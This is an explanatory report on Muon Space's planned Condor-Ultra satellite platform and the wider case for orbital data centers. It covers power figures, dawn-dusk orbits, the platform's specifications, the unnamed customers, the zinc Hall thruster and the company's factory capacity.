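# Condor-Ultra, Muon Space's planned satellite for orbital data centers

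## What is an orbital data center, and why would anyone build one?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main purpose is computing, these days mostly for artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has yet built one that compares with a large data center on the ground. Starcloud-1, a test satellite from the American startup Starcloud, reached orbit in November 2025. It was the size of a small fridge and carried one advanced Nvidia chip, as O'Callaghan reports in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (2026). Condor-Ultra, which the Californian satellite maker Muon Space announced on 3 June 2026, is a much larger satellite that could carry such chips for customers, among other equipment. Muon plans to have the first one ready in 2028 with 20 kilowatts of power, and to offer variants of up to 100 kilowatts later.

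### Data centers and their electricity

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. The computers store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models. They stand in tall cabinets called racks. Most of the building supports them, with transformers supplying electricity, cables carrying data, and pumps, fans and chillers removing heat. Chips need this cooling because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

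AI chips use a lot of electricity. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia B300 chips at 30.5 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. A home draws roughly one kilowatt on average, so each chip uses about as much as two homes. A rack of 72 such chips takes 140 kilowatts. At this rate, 20 kilowatts would run about ten chips, a megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) around 500, and a gigawatt (a million kilowatts) around half a million.

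Space Daily's *A typical AI-focused data centre can consume as much electricity* (2026) says that a typical AI data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes. That is roughly 100 megawatts, enough to power about 50,000 chips. Nishball and colleagues count 89 gigawatts of data center capacity outside China in 2026 and think it could reach 338 gigawatts by 2030.

Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. O'Callaghan puts their 2024 consumption at 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5% of the world total; Nishball and colleagues give a lower estimate of nearly 340. The industry worries about growth in a few places at once. In the SemiAnalysis base case, AI's share of world generation alone rises from about 0.3% now to just under 5% in 2030.

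A developer who wants 100 megawatts in one spot needs power lines, a substation and spare generation, which can take longer to build than the data center itself. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) describes an April 2026 parliamentary hearing where one British developer said the next power for a site in Harlow, which already had land and planning permission, would come in 2037. A trade body at the same hearing said most British operators wait three to eight years. In northern Virginia, Nishball and colleagues put the wait at roughly seven years. About 140 data centers accounted for 50 gigawatts of Britain's queue for the transmission grid, though the government suspects that speculative applications have inflated the queue.

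### Satellites and the dawn-dusk orbit

A satellite has a platform and a payload. The platform, or bus, is the standard body, with solar panels, a battery, thrusters, wheels that turn the craft, radios and a flight computer. The payload is whatever the customer wants in orbit, such as a camera, an antenna or a tray of AI chips. A satellite also needs radiators, panels that give off its heat as infrared light. A computing payload needs very large panels. SpaceX plans a computing satellite that measures 70 meters from wingtip to wingtip. Its *STARMIND* page lists the satellite's average computing power as 120 kilowatts, less than that of the one rack described above.

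Low Earth orbit extends to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. According to Data Centre Review's *Could the future of the data centre be in space?*, orbital data centers would operate at 400 to 1,400 kilometers, where a satellite circles the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes. On most of these orbits, the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow each time around. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such a satellite has sunlight about 60% of the time and must carry enough batteries to power its full load the rest of the time.

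A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit rarely passes through the Earth's shadow, because the orbit follows the line between day and night, passing close to both poles. It stays over that line because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the orbital plane. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns 360 degrees a year and keeps pace with the Sun, as *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains. At 500 to 1,000 kilometers, the right tilt is 97 to 99 degrees from the equator. Without this turning, the plane would keep a fixed direction among the stars as the Earth travels around the Sun, and after three months the dawn-dusk orbit would become a noon-midnight one, with a long shadow on each lap. Engineers call any orbit that keeps pace with the Sun in this way sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is one type.

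In certain seasons, the satellite still spends up to 35 minutes a day in darkness, according to SemiAnalysis, so it needs a small battery. Earth's shadow matters less in higher orbits, but signals take longer to travel. Near the point between Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft has permanent sunlight, a round trip at the speed of light takes about ten seconds. Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite is often on the far side of the world from its users, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying data through other satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way.

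### How much more power a panel gives in orbit

Published figures range from three to eight times as much, mostly because they use different ground sites for comparison.

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. At noon under a clear sky, about 1,000 reach the ground, according to Quartz (2026). Then come night, clouds, dust and winter. Engineers express what is left as a capacity factor: a plant's real output over a year, as a share of what it would make at full power around the clock. For large American solar farms this averaged about 25%. For a panel in dawn-dusk orbit, Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, assumes 95%. So the orbital panel receives on average 0.95 × 1,361, or about 1,290 watts per square meter, against the equivalent of 250 on the average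 American farm. That is 5.2 times as much. Other sites give other answers:

| Ground site | Capacity factor | Advantage of the same panel in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy northern site (Quartz) | 15% | 8.6 times |
| Average large US solar farm (Quartz) | 25% | 5.2 times |
| Average in Arizona (Quartz) | 29% | 4.4 times |
| Best ground case (Forethought) | 32% | 4.0 times |

Forethought's own figure is that a solar panel in orbit generates three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Elon Musk's "five times", which pv magazine quotes, fits the average American solar farm. The figure of up to eight times comes from Google's design study for a space data center, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which compares a year's energy in orbit with that of a panel at mid-latitude.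 Google Research's blog post on the project, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, shortens this to "than on earth", which leaves out the latitude. Eight is a fair maximum but a poor guide to the real choice, since nobody who wanted to run a data center on solar power would put the panels at a cloudy northern site.

In *Orbital Data Centres or Not, Space is the Future*, Muon's chief executive, Jonny Dyer, puts launch costs at five to ten times the level at which orbital AI computing could compete with large data centers on the ground.

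These ratios don't account for panel aging, which reduces orbit's advantage, or energy storage, which increases it. Cheap silicon panels age quickly in orbit; Forethought assumes that they lose 8% of their output each year. But the steadiness of sunlight in orbit probably matters more to a data center than its strength, because a ground site that runs on sunlight alone has to store power for nights and bad weather. In Forethought's model, each kilowatt of steady supply on the ground needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries, more than three days' worth.

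### The case for orbit

Supporters' first argument is that steadiness. In the right orbit the sun is "baseload power", Dyer said at an investors' meeting described in Space Capital's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Their second argument is speed. A satellite doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and SpaceX calls computing in orbit the fastest way to grow while power on Earth is hard to find. A satellite also needs no county permit, so it avoids the local opposition that data centers face on the ground. One industry count, cited by Forethought, found that more than $98 billion of American projects had been blocked or delayed by mid-2025. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, also told O'Callaghan that a satellite uses no water for cooling. These supporters all sell satellites or launches, which doesn't make them wrong, but their arguments vary widely in quality.

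The argument that orbital data centers would save water is weak. Forethought finds that even if American data centers grew a hundredfold, they would probably still account for a fairly small share of the country's water use. The argument about permits is better, though a satellite operator would still be regulated, by a few national authorities instead of many local ones.

The grid queue is the serious argument for orbit, but companies on the ground have found ways around it. They install gas turbines on site or take over the power connections of former bitcoin mines. Musk's AI company xAI had its Memphis data center running in 122 days. Nishball and colleagues argue that chip factories have replaced power as the tightest limit, and they expect enough data center space in 2027 for all the AI chips the industry can make. A satellite needs the same chips, so putting data centers in orbit would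 not ease that shortage. On this view, building in orbit is a bet that chips will later become plentiful and AI will use up the easier sources of power on the ground. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia study, takes that possibility seriously and expects the AI race to require terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of power.

A second reason to compute in orbit, which would hold even without a power shortage, is that satellites could process their own data before sending it down. Satellites that photograph the Earth or listen for radio signals collect huge amounts of data, but a satellite in low orbit stays in reach of any one ground station for only five to seven minutes per pass. If it can run an AI model on board, it can send down the location of a fire first and leave the thousand pictures that show no fire for later. The Space Review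 describes a hypothetical security analyst who asks about recent troop movements and gets an answer at once, without waiting for a download. Muon is already working on something similar with FireSat, its group of wildfire-spotting satellites, which carry AI computing on board.

The consultancy Altman Solon lists this sort of work among the first that will move to orbit, and Turner (2025), in *Data Centers in Orbit*, expects it to make up the early market. It is the sounder of the two arguments today, but it justifies less computing capacity, because sorting pictures of forests doesn't require gigawatts of power.

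### Three kinds of orbital computing

People use "orbital data center" for machines that have little in common.

A satellite that processes its own data carries a camera or other sensor and a few chips. Its computer is worth having if it saves time on the link to the ground, no matter how much each calculation costs.

A satellite that sells computing does not need a sensor. Customers send it work, and it runs their model and returns the answer. This suits inference, which means running a trained AI model, because each request is independent and a single satellite can handle it. The price per calculation matters a great deal for this service because customers can usually buy the same answer from a data center on the ground.

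To replace a data center building, a cluster of satellites has to work as one computer. Training a large model, for example, requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want around 10,000. The light that a receiver catches falls with the square of the distance, so they propose flying 81 satellites within a kilometer of the central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. On a laboratory bench, they have reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction. If each of the 81 satellites had 100 kilowatts, the top of Muon's planned range, the cluster would run about 4,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number in a typical AI data center. Starcloud has instead proposed a single station with docked modules of about 40 megawatts each, which would need assembly work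 in space that no one has yet tried.

Launching many satellites would not be enough to replace a large data center on the ground. A thousand separate 100-kilowatt satellites would match a 100-megawatt building in power and could answer a great many questions sent to AI models, but they could not train a large model together without much faster links between them.

### The main difficulties

There is little dispute about what the obstacles are. Dyer regards nearly all of them as engineering problems, not physics problems, but *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a paper in which Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that the companies rely on rough calculations and that physical constraints will hold them back for a long time.

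- With no air to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only by radiating it from large panels.
- At today's launch prices, Dyer says, a large orbital data center costs eight to ten times as much as the same thing on the ground.
- Nobody can go up and replace a dead chip, and at the 9% yearly failure rate that Forethought assumes, 38% of the computing power is gone after five years.
- Radiation corrupts data and wears out electronics, although Google's AI chips survived far more than a five-year dose in a test with a proton beam.
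- Links between satellites are too slow for most training, and the radio link to the ground is narrow and regulated.
- The dawn-dusk orbit is a thin slice of low Earth orbit, in a region that already holds a lot of debris.

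## What did Muon Space announce, and is it a data center?

On 3 June 2026, Muon Space announced Condor-Ultra, a satellite platform that carries whatever payload the customer chooses. It would be a small orbital data center if it carried AI chips, or a communications or sensing satellite with a lot of power if it carried an antenna or a radar.

The first Condor-Ultra will probably be a communications satellite. Muon's president, Gregory Smirin, told Payload (*Muon Space Raises $250M Series C*, 2026) that Condor-Ultra was for an existing customer with "a communications operation", and that the same platform could grow into a full data center.

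### The announcement

Muon Space (2026) offers Condor-Ultra for networks of hundreds to thousands of satellites. Each satellite has a flat body so that many can fit in one stack inside Starship, and Muon also offers versions for two smaller rockets, SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Rocket Lab's Neutron. Customers can order it with an optional Nvidia module for running AI models in space. Muon would also operate the satellites, using software that runs them largely without human controllers.

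Muon Space's *Spacecraft Platforms*, an undated page on the company's website, lists three Condor platforms, of which Condor-Ultra is the largest. Condor-M, the only one that has flown, is in orbit. It has a 100-kilogram body and gives its payload half a kilowatt. Condor-XL has a 250-kilogram body and 4 kilowatts, and should fly for the first time in early 2027. Condor-Ultra has 20 kilowatts, 40 times as much as Condor-M.

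Reim's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center*, in Aviation Week, gives the size of the satellite's body, which Muon can make larger or smaller. Payload's *Muon Space Unveils New, Larger Satellite Bus* gives a payload weight from Smirin that is slightly higher than the one on Muon's website.

| Specification | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power for the payload | 20 kW or more | Muon Space, platform page |
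| Average power for the payload | 5 kW or more | Muon Space, platform page |
| Power of later variants | Up to 100 kW | Muon Space, June release |
| Earth-facing payload area | More than 18 m² | Muon Space, June release |
| Body | About 3 × 7 m | Reim |
| Payload mass | 350 kg or more | Muon Space, platform page |
| | Roughly 400 kg | Smirin, in Payload |
| Mass without payload | 1,500 kg | Muon Space, platform page |
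| Mass with payload | About 1,850 to 1,900 kg | Derived: sum of the masses above |
| Connection through Starlink | 25 gigabits per second | Muon Space, June release |
| Laser links between satellites | 100 gigabits per second | Muon Space, June release |
| Orbit | 475 to 1,100 km high, tilted 45° or more | Muon Space, platform page |
| Pointing accuracy | 100 arcseconds | Muon Space, platform page |
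| Lifetime | 8 years or more | Muon Space, platform page |
| First satellite (pathfinder) | Delivery in 2028 | Muon Space, June release |

These are design targets for a satellite that doesn't exist yet. Muon promises delivery in 2028, while SpaceNews' *Muon Space unveils Starship-class satellite platform for orbital data centers* gives 2028 as the year of the first launch. A satellite can wait months for a rocket after delivery, so Muon could deliver on time and still not have a Condor-Ultra in orbit that year.

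### How heavy is it?

The June release doesn't give Condor-Ultra's mass, but Smirin told SpaceNews that the satellite had three times the weight and five times the power of the 500-kilogram XL. That works out to 1,500 kilograms, which most estimates of its launch cost would start from.

That derived figure is probably too low for a satellite that is ready to fly. Muon's platform page lists 1,500 kilograms as the "bus mass", the mass of the platform alone. Adding a 350-kilogram payload brings the total to 1,850 kilograms, or 1,900 using Smirin's payload figure of 400.

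The XL offers a way to check this. Muon Space introduced it as a "500-kilogram-class" satellite, and its listed body and maximum payload total 550 kilograms. A loaded Condor-Ultra would therefore weigh 3.4 times as much as a loaded XL, which is close to the "three times" that Smirin, the company's president, gave a reporter. Comparing the bodies alone would give six times. So 1,850 kilograms is the better estimate, and 1,500 kilograms is the weight of the platform without its payload. Muon doesn't specify whether the 1,500 kilograms includes propellant. If it doesn't, the satellite would be heavier.

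The XL can carry more than its own weight in payload. Condor-Ultra's body is 1,250 kilograms heavier than the XL's, but it carries only about 50 to 100 kilograms more payload. The extra weight mainly gives the customer power and a large surface to mount equipment on.

### Twenty kilowatts, but for how long?

Condor-Ultra's payload can draw 20 kilowatts or more at its peak, according to Muon's platform page. In the June release, Muon gives the figure as "20kW power" without saying whether it applies to the payload or the whole satellite. The platform page also lists a "Payload OAP" of 5 kilowatts or more. Muon doesn't define the abbreviation, but in the satellite industry it normally stands for orbit-average power, the average power the payload can draw over one orbit.

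On a 95-minute orbit, a payload limited to an average of 5 kilowatts could run at 20 kilowatts for about 24 minutes, then would have to stay off for the other 71. Twenty kilowatts would run about ten AI chips, while 5 kilowatts would run only two or three continuously. SpaceNews called the 20 kilowatts "baseline" power, which sounds continuous, so anyone who read only the June news reports could easily have thought the satellite was four times as capable as Muon's table shows.

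Condor-Ultra could get more power in an orbit with more sunlight. Muon specifies the platform for "all beta angles", where the beta angle is the angle between the plane of the orbit and the direction of the Sun. That range includes orbits where the satellite spends a good part of each lap in the Earth's shadow. If its solar panels can supply an average of 5 kilowatts with sunlight 60% of the time, as in a typical low orbit, they could supply roughly 5 ÷ 0.6, or a little over 8 kilowatts, in permanent sunlight.

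This rough calculation leaves out the platform's own consumption and battery losses, which would both raise the answer somewhat, and Muon's figures are minimums. But it suggests that shadow alone doesn't explain a four-to-one ratio. Muon seems to have planned for payloads that work in bursts. The XL has the same ratio, with 4 kilowatts at peak and 1 on average.

A data center needs steady power because its owner has paid for expensive chips and wants them busy day and night. High peak power with a modest average suits a communications satellite, which handles most of its traffic over populated land, or a radar satellite, which transmits only when it is imaging a target.

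### What Muon has not disclosed

Muon has published more than the first news reports suggested, including a range of orbits and a lifetime. Several things that matter for a data center are still missing:

- **The price.** Muon advertises low unit costs for large orders but gives no figure for one satellite.
- **The radiators.** Muon describes the cooling design as suited to data centers, without giving the size, temperature or position of the panels.
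- **The solar panels.** Their area would show how much continuous power the satellite can really make.
- **The 100-kilowatt variant.** It has no date and no mass, and the 100 kilowatts could be a peak or an average. Multiplying the present platform by five gives 7,500 kilograms, but a flight computer doesn't have to grow with the solar panels, so the real figure could well be lower.
- **The first satellite's orbit.** The published range includes the dawn-dusk orbit that a data center would want, along with many others that it would not.

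Some of this may be undecided rather than secret. Payload pointed out in June that Muon's engineers have to design for a market that could change a lot before 2028. A modular body is a reasonable way to deal with that, but it also means the 100-kilowatt data center satellite is, for now, an option on an unfinished design.

### Is it a data center?

Journalists mostly presented Condor-Ultra as a data center. SpaceNews and Reim mentioned orbital data centers in their headlines, as did Via Satellite in *Muon Space Debuts High-Power ‘Ultra’ Satellite Designed for Orbital Data Centers*. In its own headline, Muon called the satellite a "Starship-Class Spacecraft Platform Built for Scale" and didn't mention data centers.

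The journalists had a basis for the idea in Muon's release, though. In the text, Muon lists communications first, sensing second and computing third, and in one place it calls the computing satellites "emerging". But orbital data centers are the only use that gets its own section, where Muon describes the power, cooling and networking as "designed from the ground up" for them.

The specifications are more informative than the wording, and most of them point toward communications and sensing. Apart from the power, the clearest example is the Earth-facing (nadir) surface. Muon promises more than 18 square meters of it for the payload and describes this area as available "for sensors and instruments". The body measures about 3 by 7 meters, or 21 square meters, so around 86% of one broad face is free for the customer's equipment.

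An antenna needs such a surface because its performance depends directly on its area. Engineers measure how strongly an antenna concentrates a signal by its gain:

gain = 4π × area ÷ wavelength²

Doubling the area doubles the gain, so the satellite can pick up a transmitter half as strong. Mobile phones work at frequencies around 2 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 15 centimeters and an ideal antenna of 18 square meters would have a gain of about 10,000. A large antenna also makes a narrow beam. From 500 kilometers up, its beam would cover a patch of ground roughly 10 by 30 kilometers, and the satellite could reuse the same frequency for another patch some distance away.

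Muon is already preparing a smaller satellite of this sort. Hubble Network, a startup that connects Bluetooth devices by satellite, will put a phased-array antenna on the XL. This flat panel of small antennas can steer a beam without moving. According to Via Satellite's *Muon Space Boosted by Hubble Network Deal* (2025), Muon expects the new receiver to be 20 times as powerful as the one on Hubble's earlier, much smaller satellites, and to detect devices that transmit with a thirtieth of the power.

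Chips need electricity, a data link and a way to lose heat, but they don't need a view of the Earth. The Earth-facing side of the satellite is a poor place to lose heat. Dyer, who runs Muon, described deep space to Space Capital's audience as a free heat sink, close to absolute zero. The Earth is much warmer and also reflects sunlight, so a radiator facing it would absorb energy that offset part of the heat it gave off. A customer could still mount chips behind the Earth-facing panel and put the radiators elsewhere, but a buyer of computing has little reason to pay for that large surface.

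The pointing accuracy is weaker evidence. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and an error of 100 arcseconds from 500 kilometers up moves the aim by about 240 meters on the ground. That hardly matters for a radio beam many kilometers wide, but it would be a drawback for a camera that takes detailed pictures. Muon holds its two smaller platforms to 15 arcseconds. A computing satellite could work with either figure, so the looser pointing is evidence against photography more than against data centers.

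The eight-year lifetime also suits a communications company better, since an antenna that works well in its first year should still be useful in its eighth. At the failure rate Forethought assumed, more than half of the AI chips would fail in that time, and nobody could replace them. The rest would be several generations behind the newest chips on the ground.

A Condor-Ultra full of chips would be a data center, though even the 100-kilowatt variant would supply less power than a single rack uses on the ground. The first version would more naturally serve as a radar or communications satellite with a few chips to process its own data. Muon's platform page has a similar emphasis, listing "next-generation connectivity" first, then "active-ISR" (surveillance with instruments such as radar that send out their own signal), and computing last.

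Dyer's own claims about orbital data centers are more restrained than those in the release. In an essay on the future of space, he wrote that they "are not the real story" and described satellites of that class as "hard, unproven engineering". He expects computing to move into orbit step by step, starting with national security work and with data that is better kept in space. That view fits well with a communications satellite that can later take more power and chips, and less well with a platform "designed from the ground up" for data centers. The quoted phrase is best read as describing where Muon hopes to take the design.

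### Who has ordered one?

Muon has named no customer for Condor-Ultra, and its statements about customers are hard to pin down.

SpaceNews reported in June that the first launch was planned for 2028 "after securing customers". This could mean that Muon already had customers or that it still needed to secure them before launching. Smirin suggested that it already had them. He told SpaceNews that Condor-Ultra was for both data centers and communications, and that "we have customers across all of these categories", but declined to name any. He also said the pathfinder was "not a speculative platform", because Muon was building it for customers who were "already engaged".

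A company can be engaged without having signed anything. It may have discussed its requirements, paid for a study or reserved a place in the queue. Smirin was more specific in his August interview with Payload, where he mentioned one existing customer and its line of business. But "existing" may mean only that the customer has ordered other satellites from Muon. Smirin didn't describe a contract for Condor-Ultra, and he presented the data center as something the platform could become. In the published remarks, he didn't repeat that Muon had a data center customer.

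Who might the communications customer be? Via Satellite's *Muon Space Raises $250M Series C to Build Large-Scale Constellations* (2026) names four of Muon's customers:

- Earth Fire Alliance, which watches for wildfires
- Sierra Nevada Corporation, which detects radio signals
- Hydrosat, which takes thermal images of land
- Hubble Network

Hubble is the obvious guess because it is the only one of the four whose main business is communications, but the customer could just as well be one that Muon has never named. The Bluetooth devices that Hubble connects send very little data, and it isn't clear why Hubble would need five times the power of the XL before the XL has flown.

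Muon has more than 50 satellites in development, including 13 with a launch booked in the next year, but it hasn't published how many of the total are Condor-Ultras. Smirin told Payload that Muon's pipeline was "quite a bit above $10B". A pipeline is a list of sales a company hopes to make, so the figure measures interest rather than orders.

The evidence for data center customers is thinner. In the June release, Muon says that "feasibility work with hyperscalers", the companies that run very large data centers, shaped the design, but it doesn't name any of them. Google is a natural candidate, since it has published its own design study for a space data center and joined Muon's funding round in August. But investing in Muon doesn't commit Google to buying satellites, and companies commission feasibility studies when they don't yet know whether they want to buy. Dyer argued at the Space Capital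 event that every hyperscaler has to think about computing in orbit, and that a very small share of Google's roughly $100 billion in yearly data center spending would buy a lot of it. That is probably true, but Muon sells satellites and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

Little has changed since. When it announced the $250 million round on 20 August, Muon Space (2026) said it was investing in AI computing in orbit, among other things, but didn't name Condor-Ultra. On 10 September, Muon Space (2026) reported that its Starlight thruster, which runs on zinc, had worked in orbit for the first time. Condor-Ultra is supposed to use Starlight propulsion. A second-generation thruster for larger spacecraft should have its first test in orbit in early 2027. In October, Muon appointed a chief product officer and a head of strategy, according to SatNews' *Muon Space Appoints Chief Product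 Officer and Head of Strategy* (2026). As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, no company has come forward as the buyer of the first Condor-Ultra.

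## Can Muon Space build it?

Muon can probably build a working Condor-Ultra, though perhaps not by 2028. There is much less reason to think it could build hundreds a year. Since its founding in 2021, it has put 11 satellites into orbit, all far smaller than Condor-Ultra.

### The company and its record

Five veterans of the space industry founded Muon, according to the company's website. Jonny Dyer, the chief executive, came from Skybox Imaging, an early maker of small satellites that photograph the Earth. Google bought Skybox in 2014. Dyer had earlier been an engineer at SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to *The Mission Scale Infrastructure Layer for Space*, an essay by Eclipse, the investment firm that led Muon's latest funding round.

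Muon provides the satellite platform, instruments, rocket and ground crew under one contract, according to SiliconANGLE's *Muon Space raises $250M at $1.5B valuation to scale up satellite output* (2026). A traditional satellite maker sells only the platform and leaves the customer to find the rest. Muon's approach could appeal to a computing company that has never operated a satellite.

Muon Space launched one satellite in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and seven in 2026. They went up on six launches. In August the company reported that every mission had succeeded. Its website still listed 11 satellites in September, and no further launch had become public by early December.

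Six of this year's seven satellites belong to two customers. Three make up Sierra Nevada Corporation's Vindlér 2.0, which went into orbit on 30 March. They locate radio transmitters, including those on ships trying to stay hidden (SNC 2026). They fly in formation and exchange data, which no Muon satellites had done before. The other three are the first operational satellites of FireSat, the wildfire service. The seventh is probably SERT-III, a small craft that Muon built to test its thruster.

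FireSat is the better guide to Muon's engineering, because Muon made the infrared camera as well as the satellite. A trial satellite, Protoflight, launched in March 2025. Muon Space (2026) reported that in its first year Protoflight took more than a million images and detected a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites watching the region had missed. The three satellites that followed can detect a fire five meters across. Muon says in the same release that it designed, built and launched Protoflight in less than a year, but says on its website that this took sixteen months. The two figures may be counted from different starting points, and either would be quick for a new satellite.

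Muon's record on schedules is mixed. In June 2025 its president, Smirin, was aiming to launch five satellites that year, according to Via Satellite's *Muon Space Expands Series B and Buys Propulsion Startup* (2025), but Muon launched two. A late rocket or customer can cause such a delay, so it doesn't prove that Muon builds slowly.

This year has gone better. Around the start of 2026, Muon had 20 satellites scheduled for the next 20 months, according to Space Daily. Seven have flown, leaving 13, the number Muon still had booked in August. If those are the same 13 satellites, the schedule has held so far.

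### From half a kilowatt to twenty

The table compares Muon's three platforms, using the figures that Muon Space publishes. The loaded masses are sums of the listed body and payload.

| | Condor-M | Condor-XL | Condor-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power for the payload | 0.5 kW | 4 kW | 20 kW |
| Average power for the payload | 0.2 kW | 1 kW | 5 kW |
| Mass with a full payload | 160 kg | 550 kg | 1,850 kg |
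| Total change of speed the thruster can give | 3 km/s | 2 km/s | 0.6 km/s |
| First flight | In orbit now | Early 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |

Muon has to increase average power fivefold to reach the XL, then fivefold again to reach Condor-Ultra. It hasn't flown the XL yet. If the XL launches on time, Muon will have between nine months and two years to learn from it before Condor-Ultra is due, and it will have to settle much of the larger design before then.

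More power also changes the electrical design. Small satellites often distribute electricity at about 28 volts. At that voltage, half a kilowatt requires 18 amperes, which an ordinary cable can carry, but 20 kilowatts requires more than 700. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so 40 times the current would produce 1,600 times the heat in the same cable. Engineers avoid this by raising the voltage, but high-voltage solar panels can spark in the thin, electrically charged gas of low orbit. Large communications satellites have handled around 20 kilowatts for years, so solutions exist, but Muon has not yet had to apply them.

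The XL will also test Muon's production. The XL's first customer, Hubble Network, now flies seven very small satellites with about 100 antennas each, and wants more than 2,000 antennas on each XL, according to Payload's *Muon Space Unveils the First Mission of its Upgraded Bus*. Two demonstration satellites should launch in the first half of 2027, and Hubble wants all 60 satellites working by the end of 2028. To meet that schedule, Muon would have to launch about three XLs a month. It has launched seven satellites of all kinds so far this year. It would also have to finish the first Condor-Ultra in the same period.

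### What will have flown before 2028

Muon can try out several of Condor-Ultra's parts on other satellites first:

| Part | Flight experience before the first Condor-Ultra |
|---|---|
| Flight computer, software and operations | Earlier versions in orbit now |
| Zinc thruster | First fired in space in 2026; larger version due for a test in early 2027 |
| Laser links through Starlink | First Muon test due in 2027 |
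| Power system | 4 kW on the XL in 2027; nothing near 20 kW |
| Radiators for a 20 kW payload | None announced |
| Flat body that stacks in a rocket | None announced |
| Nvidia computing module | None announced on a Muon satellite |

The first Condor-Ultra is apparently for a communications customer, so it may not need the Nvidia module. But the power system, radiators and flat body make it a new class of satellite, and Muon has announced no earlier flight for any of them at full size.

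Muon plans to skip the stripped-down test satellite that companies often fly before they build the product. Smirin told SpaceNews that the first satellite, called the pathfinder, would be a complete production model. This could save a year or more if everything works. But if a radiator leaked or a solar panel jammed, Muon would discover it on a customer's satellite, possibly with copies already being built.

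Muon was more cautious with FireSat. It flew Protoflight for more than a year before launching the next three satellites, and used what it learned to improve them. If it does the same with the first Condor-Ultra, a large fleet would come no earlier than 2029 or 2030.

### The zinc thruster

Smirin says Muon does 95% of its production in-house, and Dyer gave a similar figure for the XL, more than 90%. Neither explained whether this counts parts, cost or working hours, so the figures are hard to check. Working in-house lets Muon change two parts together without negotiating with two suppliers, and keep the profit that each supplier would have charged. But it also has to pay to develop every part, and has no other supplier to turn to when one fails.

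Its thruster is the best example. In 2025 Muon bought Starlight Engines, a startup that Todd Bailey and Mark Hopkins had founded three years earlier to build Hall thrusters that run on zinc.

A Hall thruster pushes a satellite forward by shooting ions, or charged atoms, out of the back. It has a ring-shaped channel, open at one end, with a voltage along its length and a magnetic field across it. The magnetic field traps electrons, which circle around the channel. When propellant vapor drifts in, these electrons knock other electrons off its atoms, turning them into positive ions. The ions are too heavy for the magnetic field to hold, so the voltage accelerates them out of the open end. A separate device sprays electrons into the exhaust, since otherwise the satellite would build up a negative charge and pull the ions back. The thrust is tiny, but it can continue for months.

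Most Hall thrusters use xenon or krypton, gases that must be kept under high pressure to fit a useful amount in a small tank. The satellite needs a strong tank, along with valves and regulators that mustn't leak for years. Zinc is a solid metal, so it needs no pressure and can't leak, and a heater vaporizes a little of it when the thruster runs. It is also cheap and easy to buy, while xenon is rare and expensive. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Series B Round Closed by Muon Space* describes high-pressure plumbing as the weak point of space propulsion in general.

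Zinc has drawbacks too. The heater uses electricity and needs time to warm up, and zinc vapor that drifts back can settle as a metal film on cold surfaces. That is a particular concern for a satellite with large radiators. Zinc ions also weigh half as much as xenon ions, which affects their speed:

exhaust speed = √(2 × charge × voltage ÷ mass of the ion)

At 300 volts, an ideal thruster would expel xenon at 21 kilometers per second and zinc at 30. Zinc's faster exhaust saves propellant but produces about 30% less thrust per kilowatt.

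Condor-Ultra should need little zinc propellant. At a realistic exhaust speed of 20 kilometers per second, the XL and Condor-Ultra would each need a little over 50 kilograms, or about seven liters, to make the speed changes in Muon's table. The amounts may be similar because Muon intends to give the two satellites similar tanks. Including or leaving out the propellant would change Condor-Ultra's estimated mass by only about 3%.

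Starlight designed its thruster for satellites of 100 to 500 kilograms or more, and a loaded Condor-Ultra is well above 500 kilograms. Muon Space announced that SERT-III's success in September was the first time anyone had fired a zinc Hall thruster in space. Muon still has to show that a larger one can last for Condor-Ultra's eight-year lifetime.

### Can the factory make 500 a year?

Muon's factory in San Jose, California, officially opened on 22 June 2026. Muon says the plant will be able to build up to 500 satellites a year by 2027. Muon doesn't expect to deliver the first Condor-Ultra until 2028, so that figure must include other models.

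The figure of 500 satellites is also older than Condor-Ultra. *Muon Space secures $146 million to scale satellite manufacturing and defense constellations* (Oxford, 2025) reported it in June 2025 for satellites of 100 to 500 kilograms or more. A year later, Muon Space (2026) gave the same figure for satellites of 100 to 1,500 kilograms or more. The building still had 70,000 square feet of manufacturing space and 30,000 square feet of cleanrooms. Because Muon tripled the upper weight without lowering the figure, 500 is best understood as a maximum for mostly small satellites.

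Floor space gives a rough check. If Muon built 500 satellites a year and each spent three months in the factory, 125 would be there at any moment. Condor-Ultra's body covers about 21 square meters, so 125 of them lying flat would take up 2,600 of the cleanrooms' 2,800 square meters, leaving almost no room for people and equipment. If Muon cut the time to one month, the satellites would take up less than a third of the floor. It could also stand them on edge or do some of the work outside the cleanrooms. So building 500 Condor-Ultras a year isn't physically impossible, but it would require a production line closer to a car maker's than to anything Muon has run.

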